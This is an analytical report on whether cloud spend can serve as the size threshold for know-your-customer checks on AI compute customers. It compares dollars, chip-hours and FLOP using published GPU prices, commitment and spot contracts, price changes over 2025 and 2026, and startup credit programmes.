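# Cloud spend as a measure of a customer's compute when prices, credits and equity deals differ

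## Why checks on cloud customers need a unit of size

Cloud spend is the money a customer pays a cloud provider for computing. Several AI governance proposals would require providers to find out who their largest customers are and what those customers are doing, and such a rule needs a measure of size. Spend is the most readily available measure because every provider bills its customers. But providers also give discounts and free credit, and invest in some customers partly with computing time, so two customers with the same bill can have received very different amounts of computing.

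### Renting accelerators

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of accelerators (chips for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium) running together for weeks or months. Few developers can afford data centres on that scale, so most rent. The provider supplies the building, power and chips, and the customer runs its own software on the chips over a network. Customers can reserve machines for days or months, or rent them on demand. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers bill on-demand use in steps of anywhere from seconds to hours. Allison and Triolo (2024) report in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* that in 2024 Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of a world market for rented infrastructure worth roughly $180 billion. Allison and Triolo also note that AI developers cover part of their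 research costs with cloud credits.

A cloud provider knows how much hardware each customer has and for how long, but it knows little about what the hardware is doing, because its terms of service generally keep it from looking at customers' code and data. For AI, the amount of hardware is still informative, because the most capable models have tended to take the most computing to train.

Governance researchers want cloud providers to look harder at large customers than at small ones, partly because investigating every customer in depth would be expensive and intrusive. It would also turn up very little, since providers serve individuals, small firms and government agencies, and hardly any of them are building a frontier model. Heim and colleagues point out that filtering by size leaves a small number of companies, and that a provider can ask detailed questions about them without collecting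 much personal data on individuals.

### Egan and Heim's proposal

Such checks are modelled on the "know your customer" (KYC) rules in banking, which require banks to establish who their clients are and to look more closely at the risky ones. Brad Smith of Microsoft called for something similar in AI in May 2023. That October, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a scheme for the US government to adopt in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Under KYC rules for compute, a provider would have to establish who a customer is and, for riskier customers, what they are doing.

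Egan and Heim would apply the full check to any customer, American or foreign, whose computing passes a set threshold. The provider would verify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, meaning the people who control it or own at least a quarter of it. It would also ask broadly what the computing is for, watch for use that doesn't fit the answer, keep records, and report customers who match the government's "high-risk" profile. Smaller customers could get a light identity check, which would make two tiers of due diligence.

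Egan and Heim set the threshold in computing operations and suggested starting at the quantity used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were among the leading models of 2023. Only a handful of models would have exceeded it. They wanted government and industry to review the figure regularly, lowering it as algorithms improve and get more capability from the same computing, and raising it if society becomes better at handling the risks. They preferred operations partly because providers already count the hours for which they rent out each chip, since they bill by them, and can convert those hours into operations.

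With a running total, though, nobody can be sure in advance which customers will cross the threshold. Egan and Heim answered that in practice a provider knows about the big ones beforehand, since an order for thousands of scarce chips, worth tens of millions of dollars, goes through a sales team. For the rest, they proposed that the provider track each customer's total and set warnings, for example at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached 100% without having passed the check would lose access.

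Egan and Heim expected few customers to be near the threshold between tiers, because frontier developers use orders of magnitude more computing than everyone else. If the gap is that wide, a measure that is off by 20% will put almost nobody in the wrong tier, and even a poor unit may be good enough. But they had no billing data to support this expectation, and a unit can be off by far more than 20%.

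A size threshold covers only large-scale AI, whatever its unit. Egan and Heim accept that some small models already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and that their scheme would miss them. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, make a similar point about the computing that weapons work requires. Other safeguards have to address these smaller-scale risks.

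The US Commerce Department proposed customer-identification rules for cloud providers in 2024. Avellar and Grunewald now want auditors to verify how much computing each cloud customer has received, perhaps starting with customers above a certain number of GPU-hours in a quarter. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November 2026, a US export rule has applied a size threshold to data centres that serve companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is measured in chip performance, not dollars.

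### Chip-hours, operations and dollars

The simplest unit of rented computing is the chip-hour, which is one accelerator made available to a customer for one hour. A thousand accelerators for a day come to 24,000 chip-hours. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) use a similar measure in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, where they call computing "large-scale" if it would occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months.

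A new chip, however, can do as much work in an hour as an old one does in several. The second unit, the FLOP (floating-point operation), accounts for this by counting the basic steps of arithmetic a chip performs. It is easy to confuse FLOP, a quantity of work, with FLOP per second, a rate. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that rate, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, or 168 chip-hours.

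That figure assumes the chip always runs at full speed, which real chips don't. Two published estimates for the same job, a training run of 10^26 operations on Nvidia's H100 chip, show how much this matters. Heim and colleagues estimate that it would take about 60,000 chips running for 90 days, or about 130 million chip-hours. Heim and Koessler estimate a cost of $70 million at $1.80 per chip-hour, which implies only about 39 million chip-hours. The estimates differ by a factor of more than three because they assume very different amounts of useful work per chip-hour.

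It is therefore safer to sort customers by what the provider supplied than by what the customer got out of it. Compute volume here means the computing a provider supplies to a customer over a period, measured in FLOP or in chip-hours weighted by chip performance. The provider can count it without inspecting the customer's work. It is also an upper limit on the computing that any single project could have used. The project may have used much less. Egan and Heim note that a developer's total use can be two to four times what the final training run takes.

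Money enters through one line of arithmetic:

spend = chip-hours × price paid per chip-hour

Spend tracks compute reliably only when customers pay the same price for the same chip. Ranking customers by spend would then give the same order as ranking them by chip-hours, and the choice between the two would hardly matter. Suppose two customers, Aster and Birch, rent the same model of chip for a 90-day quarter. Aster pays a high rate, and Birch has negotiated a very low one.

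| | Aster | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Bill for the quarter | $12 million | $12 million |
| Price paid per chip-hour | $5 | $1 |
| Chip-hours supplied | 2.4 million | 12 million |
| Equivalent in chips running non-stop | about 1,100 | about 5,600 |

Birch has had five times as much computing as Aster for the same money. Suppose a regulator wants full checks from 10 million chip-hours upwards, but writes the rule in dollars, assuming a typical price of $3 per chip-hour. The threshold becomes $30 million, with warnings at $15 million and $24 million. Birch is already past the intended limit and has not set off the first warning. If Aster's business grows, it will reach the full threshold at 6 million chip-hours, well short of the intended 10 million. Changing the dollar threshold does not help, because any figure low enough to catch Birch's bill catches Aster's too.

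The prices here are made up. How much real prices differ depends on the type of contract. Heim and Koessler list unknown discounts among the reasons estimates of training costs disagree.

Prices also change over time. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computing a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that pace, a customer just under a fixed dollar threshold could have twice as much computing about two years later and still be under it. A dollar threshold does have the advantage of keeping the checks on customers with large budgets, while a fixed threshold in FLOP gradually takes in smaller firms, for whom compliance is a heavier burden. But the argument for checking large customers was about what their computing could do, and a fixed dollar threshold lets customers have more computing each year without being checked.

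### Why money works for banks

Banks have used dollar thresholds for decades. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual for US bank examiners, tells banks to add together smaller transactions across all branches when they know the same person is behind them.

Money is the natural unit for money laundering checks because the authorities are policing the movement of money, and a $10,000 cash deposit counts as $10,000 whoever makes it. In the cloud, the authorities care about computing, and the payment is only a stand-in for it.

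Some of the banks' problems also apply to cloud providers. The best known is "structuring", in which a customer breaks a large sum into small ones to stay under the reporting threshold. Under the structuring appendix of FFIEC's examiners' manual, this counts as structuring even when the customer spreads the sums over several banks and several days. Egan and Heim expect AI developers to try the equivalent. Dollar thresholds need updating in banking too. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, has suggested adjusting the reporting threshold as one way to reduce the number of unused reports, and the Treasury was considering higher thresholds in September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

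### What a tier unit has to do

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is a good basis for regulating AI models because, among other reasons, it tracks risk, costs little to measure, is hard to evade, and can be estimated before training begins. Most of these reasons also apply to customers, and they give five requirements for a unit that sorts customers into tiers.

The unit must rank customers correctly by size, but it doesn't have to measure each customer's size exactly. If it overstates every customer's size by 30%, the regulator can raise the threshold by 30% and the checks will cover the same customers. Changing the threshold can't correct errors that differ between customers, such as those caused by discounts.

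The measure of a customer's size must be available early enough to act on. A check that begins after the last invoice for a training run is too late to stop the run. Spend is available reasonably early, because a large contract usually specifies a sum at signing. But the contract will often specify a quantity of computing too, so the provider may know the chip-hours just as soon.

The unit must resist manipulation. Customers can defeat any unit that each provider measures alone by splitting an order across providers, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) and Avellar and Grunewald both observe. The usual remedy is for providers to share information, which may conflict with antitrust law in the United States. Spend has a further weakness, because a provider and a customer can agree on a low price and make up the difference in another form, such as shares. A provider that owns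 part of its customer also has little reason to want that customer in a stricter tier. Chip-hours are harder to manipulate in this way. Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find it very hard, perhaps impossible, to falsify the billing records of which hardware they had and for how long.

The unit must also be easy to collect and should reveal little about the customer's work. Spend and chip-hours both meet these requirements, since both are already in the billing system and neither discloses code, data or model design. However, anyone who has both numbers can divide spend by chip-hours to learn the customer's private rate, so providers may be reluctant to release them together.

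### Four questions to ask of a bill

How far spend misstates a customer's compute depends on what the bill records and how much compute the provider supplied in return. The bill may record a cash payment, a credit used up, or a minimum sum owed whether or not the customer used the machines. A discount makes a customer look smaller than it is and may leave it in a tier with too few checks. A charge for idle capacity makes it look larger and creates some needless paperwork, which is the less serious error for a safety rule.

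A provider can correct this error because it knows the rate it agreed and can calculate the chip-hours from the bill, or look them up. A regulator, investor or journalist who has only a dollar figure from a press release has to guess the price, and for Aster and Birch a wrong guess would be off by a factor of five.

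## One GPU cluster at list, committed and spot prices

Aster and Birch's prices, which differ by a factor of five, are invented, but published prices differ by about as much. For example, a cluster of 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips rented continuously for 30 days provides 720,000 chip-hours under any contract. The H100 is no longer Nvidia's newest chip, but Amazon, Google and the specialist GPU clouds all still rent it out. They mostly do so in machines of eight chips, so the cluster is 125 machines.

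In April 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS) listed such a machine in northern Virginia at $55.04 an hour, or $6.88 per chip, according to Holori's *AWS p5.48xlarge Price*. Google's list price was $11.06 per chip in its cheapest region, according to an undated independent listing, *Google Compute Engine Machine Type a3-highgpu-8g*. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in GPUs, charged $8.07 in early December 2026. The commitment and spot rates below come from the same three sources, and the rates for reserved dates come from AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* and Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing*.

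| Provider and contract | Price per chip-hour | Bill for the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Google, list price | $11.06 | $7.96 million |
| CoreWeave, list price | $8.07 | $5.81 million |
| Google, one-year commitment | $7.67 | $5.52 million |
| AWS, list price | $6.88 | $4.95 million |
| Google, reserved dates | $5.20 | $3.74 million |
| AWS, reserved dates | $5.19 | $3.74 million |
| Google, three-year commitment | $4.86 | $3.50 million |
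| Google, lowest spot price | $4.45 | $3.20 million |
| AWS, one-year commitment | $4.33 | $3.12 million |
| AWS, three-year commitment | $2.97 | $2.14 million |
| CoreWeave, spot price | $2.78 | $2.00 million |
| AWS, lowest spot price | $1.95 | $1.41 million |

The highest bill is 5.7 times the lowest. Without the spot prices, which few customers could get for a whole month, the ratio is 3.7. Location can raise the ratio further, since Google's list price for the same machine reaches $15.83 per chip in its most expensive region.

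Most of the spread comes from the type of contract. At AWS alone, the list price is 2.3 times the three-year rate and 3.5 times the lowest spot price. List prices at AWS and Google differ by a factor of 1.6, so even a rule that valued all usage at list price would treat their customers differently.

### What the customer promises

A customer paying list price makes no commitment. It can return the machines after an hour, leaving the provider with idle chips until someone else wants them. At the end of the billing cycle, the provider bills for the time the customer had the machines.

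A committed-use discount moves the risk of idle chips to the customer. Under AWS's version, called a Savings Plan, the customer commits to spending a fixed amount per hour for one or three years. *One Year EC2 Instance Savings Plans are now available* (2025) announces discounts of up to 40% off list price for a one-year commitment on H100 machines. To cover the whole cluster for three years, a customer would commit to spending $2,972 every hour, or about $78 million in total. The $2.14 million in the table is one month's share of that total, but a customer who wanted the cluster for only 30 days could not get that price.

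A customer on a three-year plan owes the full amount whether or not it runs the machines. The committed price of $2.97 is 43% of the $6.88 list price, so the plan saves money if the customer uses the chips more than 43% of the time. A customer that expects to use the cluster half the time would therefore save money by committing, but dividing its bill by the committed price would give twice the computing it used.

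Because the promise is in dollars, you can't always tell from the size of a plan which chips the customer is using. The plan in the table ties the customer to one family of machines in one region. AWS also sells a more flexible plan that covers any type of machine, at $5.42 per H100-hour for a one-year term. AWS's *Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances* (2025) gives the example of a customer who moves from machines with A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to machines with H200s.

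Under the terms in Google Cloud's *GPU pricing*, a customer who wants the commitment discount on GPUs must also reserve specific capacity, and cannot change or delete the reservation until the commitment ends. The reserved machines remain available to the customer even when idle, so they count as chip-hours supplied. An AWS Savings Plan doesn't reserve any machines, so any part of the commitment left unused at the end of an hour has bought no computing. Of two customers with the same unused spend, only the one at Google could start a training run on its idle chips within minutes.

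Some customers now insure themselves against unused commitments. Stevens (2026), in *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era*, describes Archera, which takes a share of the discount as its premium and pays the customer for whatever goes unused. Customers with that protection commit to more, so the provider's bill overstates their use by a larger margin. The insurer's payment doesn't appear on that bill.

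A customer that needs a cluster for only a month can reserve dates through AWS's Capacity Blocks, at about 25% below the list price for H100s. The customer pays for the full period in advance and takes the risk of idle time, while AWS promises to have the machines available. AWS limits a block to 64 machines and a customer to 256 machines across all its blocks, according to *Capacity Blocks for ML*. The cluster here would need two blocks, and no customer could reserve more than 2,048 H100s through Capacity Blocks, far fewer than a frontier training run needs.

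The bill for a block can show how long the machines ran as well as how long they were reserved, because AWS charges for the operating system by use. In an AWS example, a customer reserves four machines for 48 hours and shuts them down an hour early. AWS charges for 192 machine-hours of reservation but only 188 of the operating system. The operating-system charge also adds to spend without adding computing. It is zero for standard Linux, but the most expensive option would add about $350,000, or 9%, to the cluster's bill.

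Spot prices apply to capacity that the provider would otherwise leave idle. The provider can take the machines back at short notice, so the customer has to save its work often and be ready to stop. In return, CoreWeave takes 66% off its list price for H100s. Google's lowest spot price is about 60% below its lowest list price. Google changes its spot prices at most once every 30 days.

At AWS, the saving from spot prices depends on the zone. DoiT's *AWS EC2 p5.48xlarge* lists spot prices for six zones in northern Virginia, from $16.53 to $54.38 per machine an hour. In the most expensive zone, the customer saves only 1% and still risks losing its machines. A customer who needs 125 machines together for a month is unlikely to find them all at the lowest price. At the average spot price that Holori recorded over one day in April 2026, the cluster would cost $2.70 million, almost twice the figure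 in the table.

### Prices that providers do not publish

Large customers often pay unpublished rates. CloudZero, which sells software for managing cloud costs, says CoreWeave discounts reserved capacity by up to 60% under multi-year contracts negotiated with each customer. At a 60% discount, the cluster would cost $2.32 million. Spheron, a CoreWeave competitor, reports that most CoreWeave customers do not pay the published rates. Google notes that its listed prices exclude rates negotiated with large customers.

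Scarcity also pushes large customers towards long contracts. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that, according to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, AWS's large committed capacity is mostly sold out through 2027. AWS keeps some capacity for on-demand customers, but practitioners who discussed Jassy's remarks reported trouble getting even ordinary machines. A customer who wanted 1,000 H100s tomorrow at list price might not get them from AWS. The customers that a size threshold is meant to find are therefore the least likely to pay list price.

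### When the money is paid

An AWS customer can book a block up to eight weeks before it starts, and AWS bills the whole price within 12 hours of the booking. If a customer books the cluster in mid-December for a start at the end of January, all $3.74 million falls in the fourth quarter and all the computing in the first quarter of the next year. A rule that compared quarterly spend with a threshold would count the money in the wrong quarter. But the early payment is a useful warning for a provider that has to check a customer before a large run begins.

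Long contracts can distort the timing more. Stevens quotes Archera's chief executive, Aran Khanna, as saying that access to Nvidia's B300, one of its newer chips, requires a two-year commitment with 25 to 30% of the price paid up front. Khanna sells insurance for such commitments, so he has an interest in stressing how onerous they are, but the terms are consistent with the shortage Jassy described.

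Suppose a customer pays 30% on signing and the rest in 24 equal monthly instalments, and uses the chips evenly throughout. Each month it receives about 4.2% of the computing. In the first month it pays about 33% of the contract price, so its spend overstates its use almost eightfold. In each later month it pays about 2.9%, so its spend understates its use by 30%. The provider can remove both errors by spreading the prepayment over the contract. An outsider who sees only quarterly payments could mistake the large first payment for heavier use.

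### How H100 prices have moved

In June 2025 AWS cut its list price for H100 machines by 44%. The new price of $6.88 per chip-hour implies an old price of about $12.29, at which the cluster would have cost $8.85 million. AWS also lowered its Savings Plan rates for H100s by 25% to 45%, depending on the plan, but only for plans that took effect after 4 June. A customer who had signed a few days earlier could be paying up to 1.8 times as much as a new customer for the same chip on the same kind of plan.

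AWS raised the price of reserved blocks twice in 2026, while the list price for H100s stayed at the lower level until at least June. In January, the rate for a machine with eight H200s rose 15%, from $34.61 to $39.80, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026) reported a second rise, of about 20%, on 1 July that included H100s. An H100 in a reserved block in Ohio cost $3.93 an hour in March 2025 and $5.19 from July 2026, an increase of 32%.

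In March 2025, an hour in a reserved block cost about a third of the list price, and by July 2026 it cost three-quarters. A regulator who still used the March 2025 discount to convert block spending into chip-hours in July 2026 would have overestimated the chip-hours by a factor of more than two.

| Date | H100 price per chip-hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $3.93 | AWS, reserved block |
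| May 2025 | about $12.29 | AWS, list |
| April 2026 | $6.88 | AWS, list |
| Earlier in 2026 | $6.16 | CoreWeave, list |
| July 2026 | $5.19 | AWS, reserved block |
| Before October 2026 | $3.85 | Nebius, list |
| October 2026 | $4.50 | Nebius, list |
| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | Median advertised rate |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Index of actual transactions |
| December 2026 | $8.07 | CoreWeave, list |

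The specialist clouds also raised their prices in 2026. An old CoreWeave price list shows the H100 at $4.76 an hour. Spheron found it listed at $6.16 earlier in 2026, and by December the price had risen another 31%. Nebius, another specialist, announced its second increase in three months, to start on 1 October, according to KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*. The Nebius rates in the table come from a screenshot circulated on social media, which 赵 described in *GPU云服务掀涨价潮* for a Chinese financial news site.

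A regulator who uses a price index to convert dollars into chip-hours will get different results depending on the index and the week. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) shows two measures of H100 rental prices 29% apart in the same week. The lower one follows transactions at specialist clouds, and the higher one is the median of 36 advertised rates from 34 providers. Both are far below the list prices at AWS and Google. Prices can also change quickly. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that the prices of two closely related Nvidia chips moved by those amounts in a single week of November.

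These increases run against the long-term trend that Heim and Koessler cite, in which a dollar buys more computing each year. At CoreWeave's list price, $10 million bought 1.6 million H100-hours earlier in 2026 and 1.2 million in December. During a shortage, a fixed dollar threshold becomes stricter, and customers can cross it without using more computing. The $1.80 per H100-hour that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024 is below every price in both tables.

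### The price of performance on different chips

Customers also choose between chips of different speeds, so a fair comparison divides the price by the chip's speed. The table below uses the prices that AWS and Google charge for reserved dates and the peak speeds that manufacturers publish for 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for AI training. The last column is the price of an hour of computing at 1,000 trillion operations a second.

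| Chip and provider | Peak speed, trillion operations per second | Price per chip-hour | Price per hour at 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 with 40 GB of memory, AWS | 312 | $1.48 | $4.73 |
| A100 with 80 GB of memory, AWS | 312 | $2.21 | $7.10 |
| H100, AWS | 989 | $5.19 | $5.25 |
| H200, AWS | 989 | $5.97 | $6.04 |
| B200, AWS | 2,250 | $12.36 | $5.49 |
| B300, AWS | 2,250 | $14.04 | $6.24 |
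| Trainium2, AWS | 667 | $2.24 | $3.35 |
| H100, Google | 989 | $5.20 | $5.26 |
| B200, Google | 2,250 | $11.28 | $5.01 |
| TPU v5p, Google | 459 | $2.94 | $6.41 |
| TPU v6e, Google | 918 | $1.89 | $2.06 |

Whether newer Nvidia chips do the same work for less money depends on the provider. At AWS, the same arithmetic costs slightly more on a B200 than on an H100, and more on an H100 than on the basic A100. At CoreWeave's list prices the order is reversed, and the same hour of work costs $13.59 on an A100, $8.16 on an H100 and $6.39 on a B200.

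Memory also affects the price. The two versions of the A100 have the same peak speed, but AWS charges 50% more for the one with twice the memory. The H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory, and it also costs more. Extra memory is useful to AI developers, but a threshold measured in operations doesn't account for it.

The providers' own chips are often much cheaper. A Google customer gets about 2.5 times as much peak computing per dollar from a TPU v6e as from an H100, and an AWS customer about 1.6 times as much from Trainium2. These are upper limits, since real work never reaches peak speed and software that runs well on one chip may run badly on another. Newer chips would also look better in 8-bit arithmetic. The H100 does it twice as fast as 16-bit, and the A100 does not support the 8-bit floating-point form that AI training uses. Still, a developer who moves its training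 from Nvidia chips to TPUs could double its computing for the same bill.

The range of prices is wider still when contracts differ as well as chips. Google rents a TPU v6e for $1.35 an hour to customers who will wait until capacity is free, or $1.47 an hour per 1,000 trillion operations a second of peak computing. The same peak computing on an A100 costs about nine times as much at CoreWeave's list price.

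### How far a dollar boundary can miss

If the regulator sets a boundary at S dollars, the computing behind a bill of exactly that size lies in this range:

S ÷ highest price ≤ chip-hours ≤ S ÷ lowest price

A customer renting only H100s at $11.06 per chip-hour, the highest price in the first table, would reach a $10 million boundary after about 900,000 chip-hours, the equivalent of 1,260 chips running for 30 days. On a fully used three-year AWS plan, the customer would reach it after 3.4 million chip-hours, or 4,670 chips for 30 days. At the lowest spot price, it would take 5.1 million chip-hours, or about 7,100 chips for 30 days. Negotiated rates below those in the table would widen the range.

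The ratio between the two ends is the highest price divided by the lowest, so it doesn't depend on S. It is 3.7 for list prices and ordinary commitments on H100s, 5.7 with spot prices, and about 9 if customers use different chips and the regulator counts operations.

The same ratio determines how far apart the spending boundaries between due diligence tiers have to be. Ordinary discounts can make the bills of two customers with the same chip-hours differ by a factor of 3.7. If each boundary is at least 3.7 times the one below it, at most one can fall between those bills, so the customers end up no more than one tier apart. The minimum spacing rises to 5.7 times with spot prices and about 9 times with different chips, so tenfold spacing would be wide enough for all the published prices here.

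Suppose instead that the boundaries only double, at 1, 2, 4 and 8 million chip-hours, and that the regulator converts them to dollars at Google's list price. A customer with 5 million chip-hours on a three-year AWS plan pays $14.9 million. At $11.06 per chip-hour, that equates to 1.3 million chip-hours, which puts the customer two tiers too low. With boundaries at 1 and 10 million, the same customer would be in the right tier, but a customer with 1.5 million chip-hours on the same plan would still be one tier too low, because 1.5 million is close to the lower boundary.

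The regulator can reduce the error by converting bills to chip-hours at a price in the middle of the range. The best choice is the geometric mean, the square root of the highest price times the lowest, which is $5.73 for list and committed prices. The estimate of a customer's chip-hours is then too high or too low by at most a factor of 1.9. If each tier boundary is double the one below it, every customer falls within one tier of its correct place, although two customers of the same size could still be two tiers apart.

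Wide spacing helps little in a scheme with only two tiers, such as Egan and Heim's, because an error of one tier gives a customer a light check instead of a full one, or the reverse. The number of customers near the boundary is what matters, and Egan and Heim expected few.

Converting spend at list prices would also understate mostly the compute of the largest customers, because long commitments and large orders earn the deepest discounts. A cautious regulator could instead convert at the lowest price a large customer is likely to pay. For a boundary of 10 million chip-hours at $2.97 per chip-hour, that means checking everyone who spends $29.7 million or more. This would catch every customer above the boundary that pays at least $2.97, but a customer paying Google's list price would face a full check at 2.7 million chip-hours. AWS, Google and CoreWeave could spare such customers that check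 by looking up the rates they pay.

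## Startup credits and GPU time given for shares

A startup with cloud credits can rent chips at list price and pay nothing until the credits run out. Some investors and GPU clouds supply chips in return for shares. A rule that counted only money paid would record little or no compute for many of these users, however much they had received.

### The three main credit programmes

AWS, Google and Microsoft give credits to startups that may become large customers. The size of the grant depends mainly on the startup's age, funding stage and investors.

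AWS's Activate programme offers $1,000 in credits to self-funded startups and up to $200,000 to startups backed by one of its partner investors (AWS, 2026). AWS's *Apply for Activate Credits* gives a lower ceiling of $100,000 and names Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator among the partners. AI startups that need more than $200,000 can ask their account manager, so the programme has no firm upper limit. The largest grants AWS has announced are up to $1 million in credits for each of the 40 startups it chose in October 2025 for an eight-week programme on generative AI (AWS, 2025).

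Google's programme offers AI startups up to $350,000 in credits over two years, according to Google Cloud's *Our AI program is built to accelerate AI Startups*. The credits cover the whole bill in the first year, up to $250,000, and 20% of it in the second, up to $100,000. To receive the full second-year amount, a startup would have to use $500,000 worth of services and pay $400,000 itself.

Microsoft releases its credits in stages. A startup gets $1,000 on joining and $5,000 once Microsoft confirms that it is a registered company. Later stages depend on use, and the $150,000 level is reserved for startups that run at least ten different services and use about $3,000 worth a month. At AWS's list price, $3,000 is not enough to rent one H100 for a month. Startups with certain investors can skip the early stages. Most of them start with $100,000, according to Microsoft, and some can reach $200,000.

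| Programme | Largest standard grant | Who can get it | When credits expire |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Activate | $200,000 | Startups up to ten years old, before their Series B funding round, with a partner investor | After one to two years |
| Google for Startups Cloud Program | $350,000 | AI startups up to five years old with venture funding | After two years |
| Microsoft for Startups | $200,000 | Private companies up to Series C, with an investor in Microsoft's network | After up to two years |

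### Whether credits can buy accelerators

The published terms for AWS, Google and Microsoft credits do not exclude GPUs or other accelerators. AWS excludes cryptocurrency mining, domain names and most third-party software. AWS's *Generative AI Accelerator* says startups can use the $1 million grant to train models, among other things. Google's credits cover its own pay-as-you-go products, which should include GPU machines and TPUs. Microsoft's credits cover nearly all Azure services.

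What a startup can buy with AWS credits depends more on the contract than on the chip. Customers can use credits for the hourly charges on a committed plan, but not for upfront fees. Read literally, that rule also excludes reserved blocks, which customers pay for entirely in advance. A startup on credits will therefore tend to rent on demand at list price, where AWS has little spare capacity.

Credits don't guarantee a startup access to GPUs. Microsoft's *Technical benefits overview* says the supply of GPU machines varies greatly between regions and startups may have to file a support request to get them. Microsoft also offers some startups short-term access to a shared cluster with H100s and A100s, which it lists separately from the credits. Using that cluster might not reduce a startup's credit balance, so even a regulator who counted credits as spending could miss that use.

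### How far the largest grant goes

At AWS's list price of $6.88 per chip-hour, a $1 million credit grant buys about 145,000 H100-hours, enough to run 64 chips for 95 days. At the list price of about $12.29 that AWS charged until June 2025, the same grant would have lasted 53 days.

| Grant | H100-hours at the provider's list price | Time on 64 chips |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, $1 million | 145,000 | 95 days |
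| AWS Activate, $200,000 | 29,000 | 19 days |
| Google, first-year maximum of $250,000 | 22,600 | 15 days |
| AWS Activate, $1,000 | 145 | 2.3 hours |

These figures assume that the startup spends everything on chips. Most startups will also need storage, databases and networking, and AWS applies credits automatically to every eligible charge, so a startup can't save them for its GPU machines. It can also spend them on other companies' AI models through Amazon's Bedrock service, where the credits pay for a model's answers and don't give the startup chips to train on.

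A $1 million grant would last longer if the startup could get AWS's one-year rate of $4.33 per chip-hour with nothing to pay upfront. It would cover 64 chips for 150 days, but the startup would then owe about $1.4 million for the rest of the year, whether or not it still needed the chips.

Changing chips could make a bigger difference. Google's maximum first-year credit buys 15 days on 64 H100s at $11.06 each per hour. If the credit also applies to the $1.35 rate for a TPU v6e, it would buy four months on 64 of those. The two chips have similar peak speeds. The amount of credit used, like cash spending, is therefore a poor guide to compute volume, because the price of similar computing power varies so much.

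The providers can avoid this problem because they meter free use like any other. Under the sponsorship terms that govern its startup credits, Microsoft takes 100% off the list price and keeps a running total of what the customer would have paid. When the total reaches a cap, the customer starts paying. To enforce the cap, Microsoft has to know which machines the startup used and for how long.

### Why small grants do little harm to a spend threshold

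Spend counts the credit-funded part of a startup's use as zero, but the missing amount is small relative to a threshold aimed at frontier developers. The $1 million grant buys about 1.5% of the 10 million chip-hours at which Aster and Birch's regulator wanted full checks. All 40 of AWS's grants together would buy 5.8 million chip-hours, which is still below that threshold.

The grant is even smaller compared with a frontier training run. Its 145,000 H100-hours would provide about 5 × 10^23 FLOP if the GPUs ran at peak speed throughout, and a training run of 10^26 operations needs almost 200 times as much.

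Startups can combine grants from different providers, but the total is still small. A startup that received the maximum from all three would have $1.55 million in credits, enough for about 206,000 H100-hours if Azure's price were the same as AWS's. Credits would also make little difference to the measured size of a large customer near the threshold. If the threshold is $30 million and credits cover $1 million of a customer's use, its spending would understate its size by about 3%.

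Credits would matter more if the regulator set a lower tier, such as a moderate check at 100,000 chip-hours. A startup running 64 H100s on AWS's largest grant would pass that threshold after 65 days without having paid anything, so a measure based on spend would miss the customers the lower tier was meant to catch. The provider could fix this by counting credits at their list value, which would put the startup's spend at $688,000 when it crossed the threshold.

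The other argument for using spend is that a startup has to identify itself to get free computing, and may tell the provider more than a paying customer has. Microsoft asks applicants with an investor code for a verified email address and phone number, the company's registered name and address, and a payment card. Google Cloud asks for public evidence of the startup's funding, or confirmation from an investor, and checks that the startup's email address matches its website. AWS requires a confidential code from the startup's investor for one of the larger Activate grants.

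The information that startups provide to get credits covers much of a light identity check, but not everything in the full check that Egan and Heim proposed. An investor's code shows that a fund has backed the company, but not who else owns a quarter of it or what it plans to train. Evidence of a funding round may name some of the owners, but Google collects it to decide whether a startup qualifies. The smallest grants require less information. An applicant without an investor code can get Microsoft's first $1,000 in credits with a name, contact details, a billing address and a card.

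Microsoft's sponsorship terms let it request documents about how a customer is using Azure, and AWS can ask for progress reports when it gives credits for an agreed project. AWS also bars government entities from Activate and can suspend a startup whose use poses a security risk. AWS and Google forbid customers to transfer credits, and can cancel them, because promotional accounts can be abused or resold.

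So the small size of the grants is the stronger defence of spend, and it depends on the threshold being high.

### Chips in return for shares

Startups often get free computing through their investors. Microsoft first gave free AI resources on Azure to startups backed by Y Combinator or by M12, Microsoft's own venture fund. It then extended the offer, including access to GPU clusters, to companies from AI Grant, Conviction and other investors (Redmond Channel Partner, *Azure AI Startups Program*, 2024). Microsoft can therefore partly own an M12-backed startup that uses its free computing, but it doesn't receive the shares in exchange for that computing.

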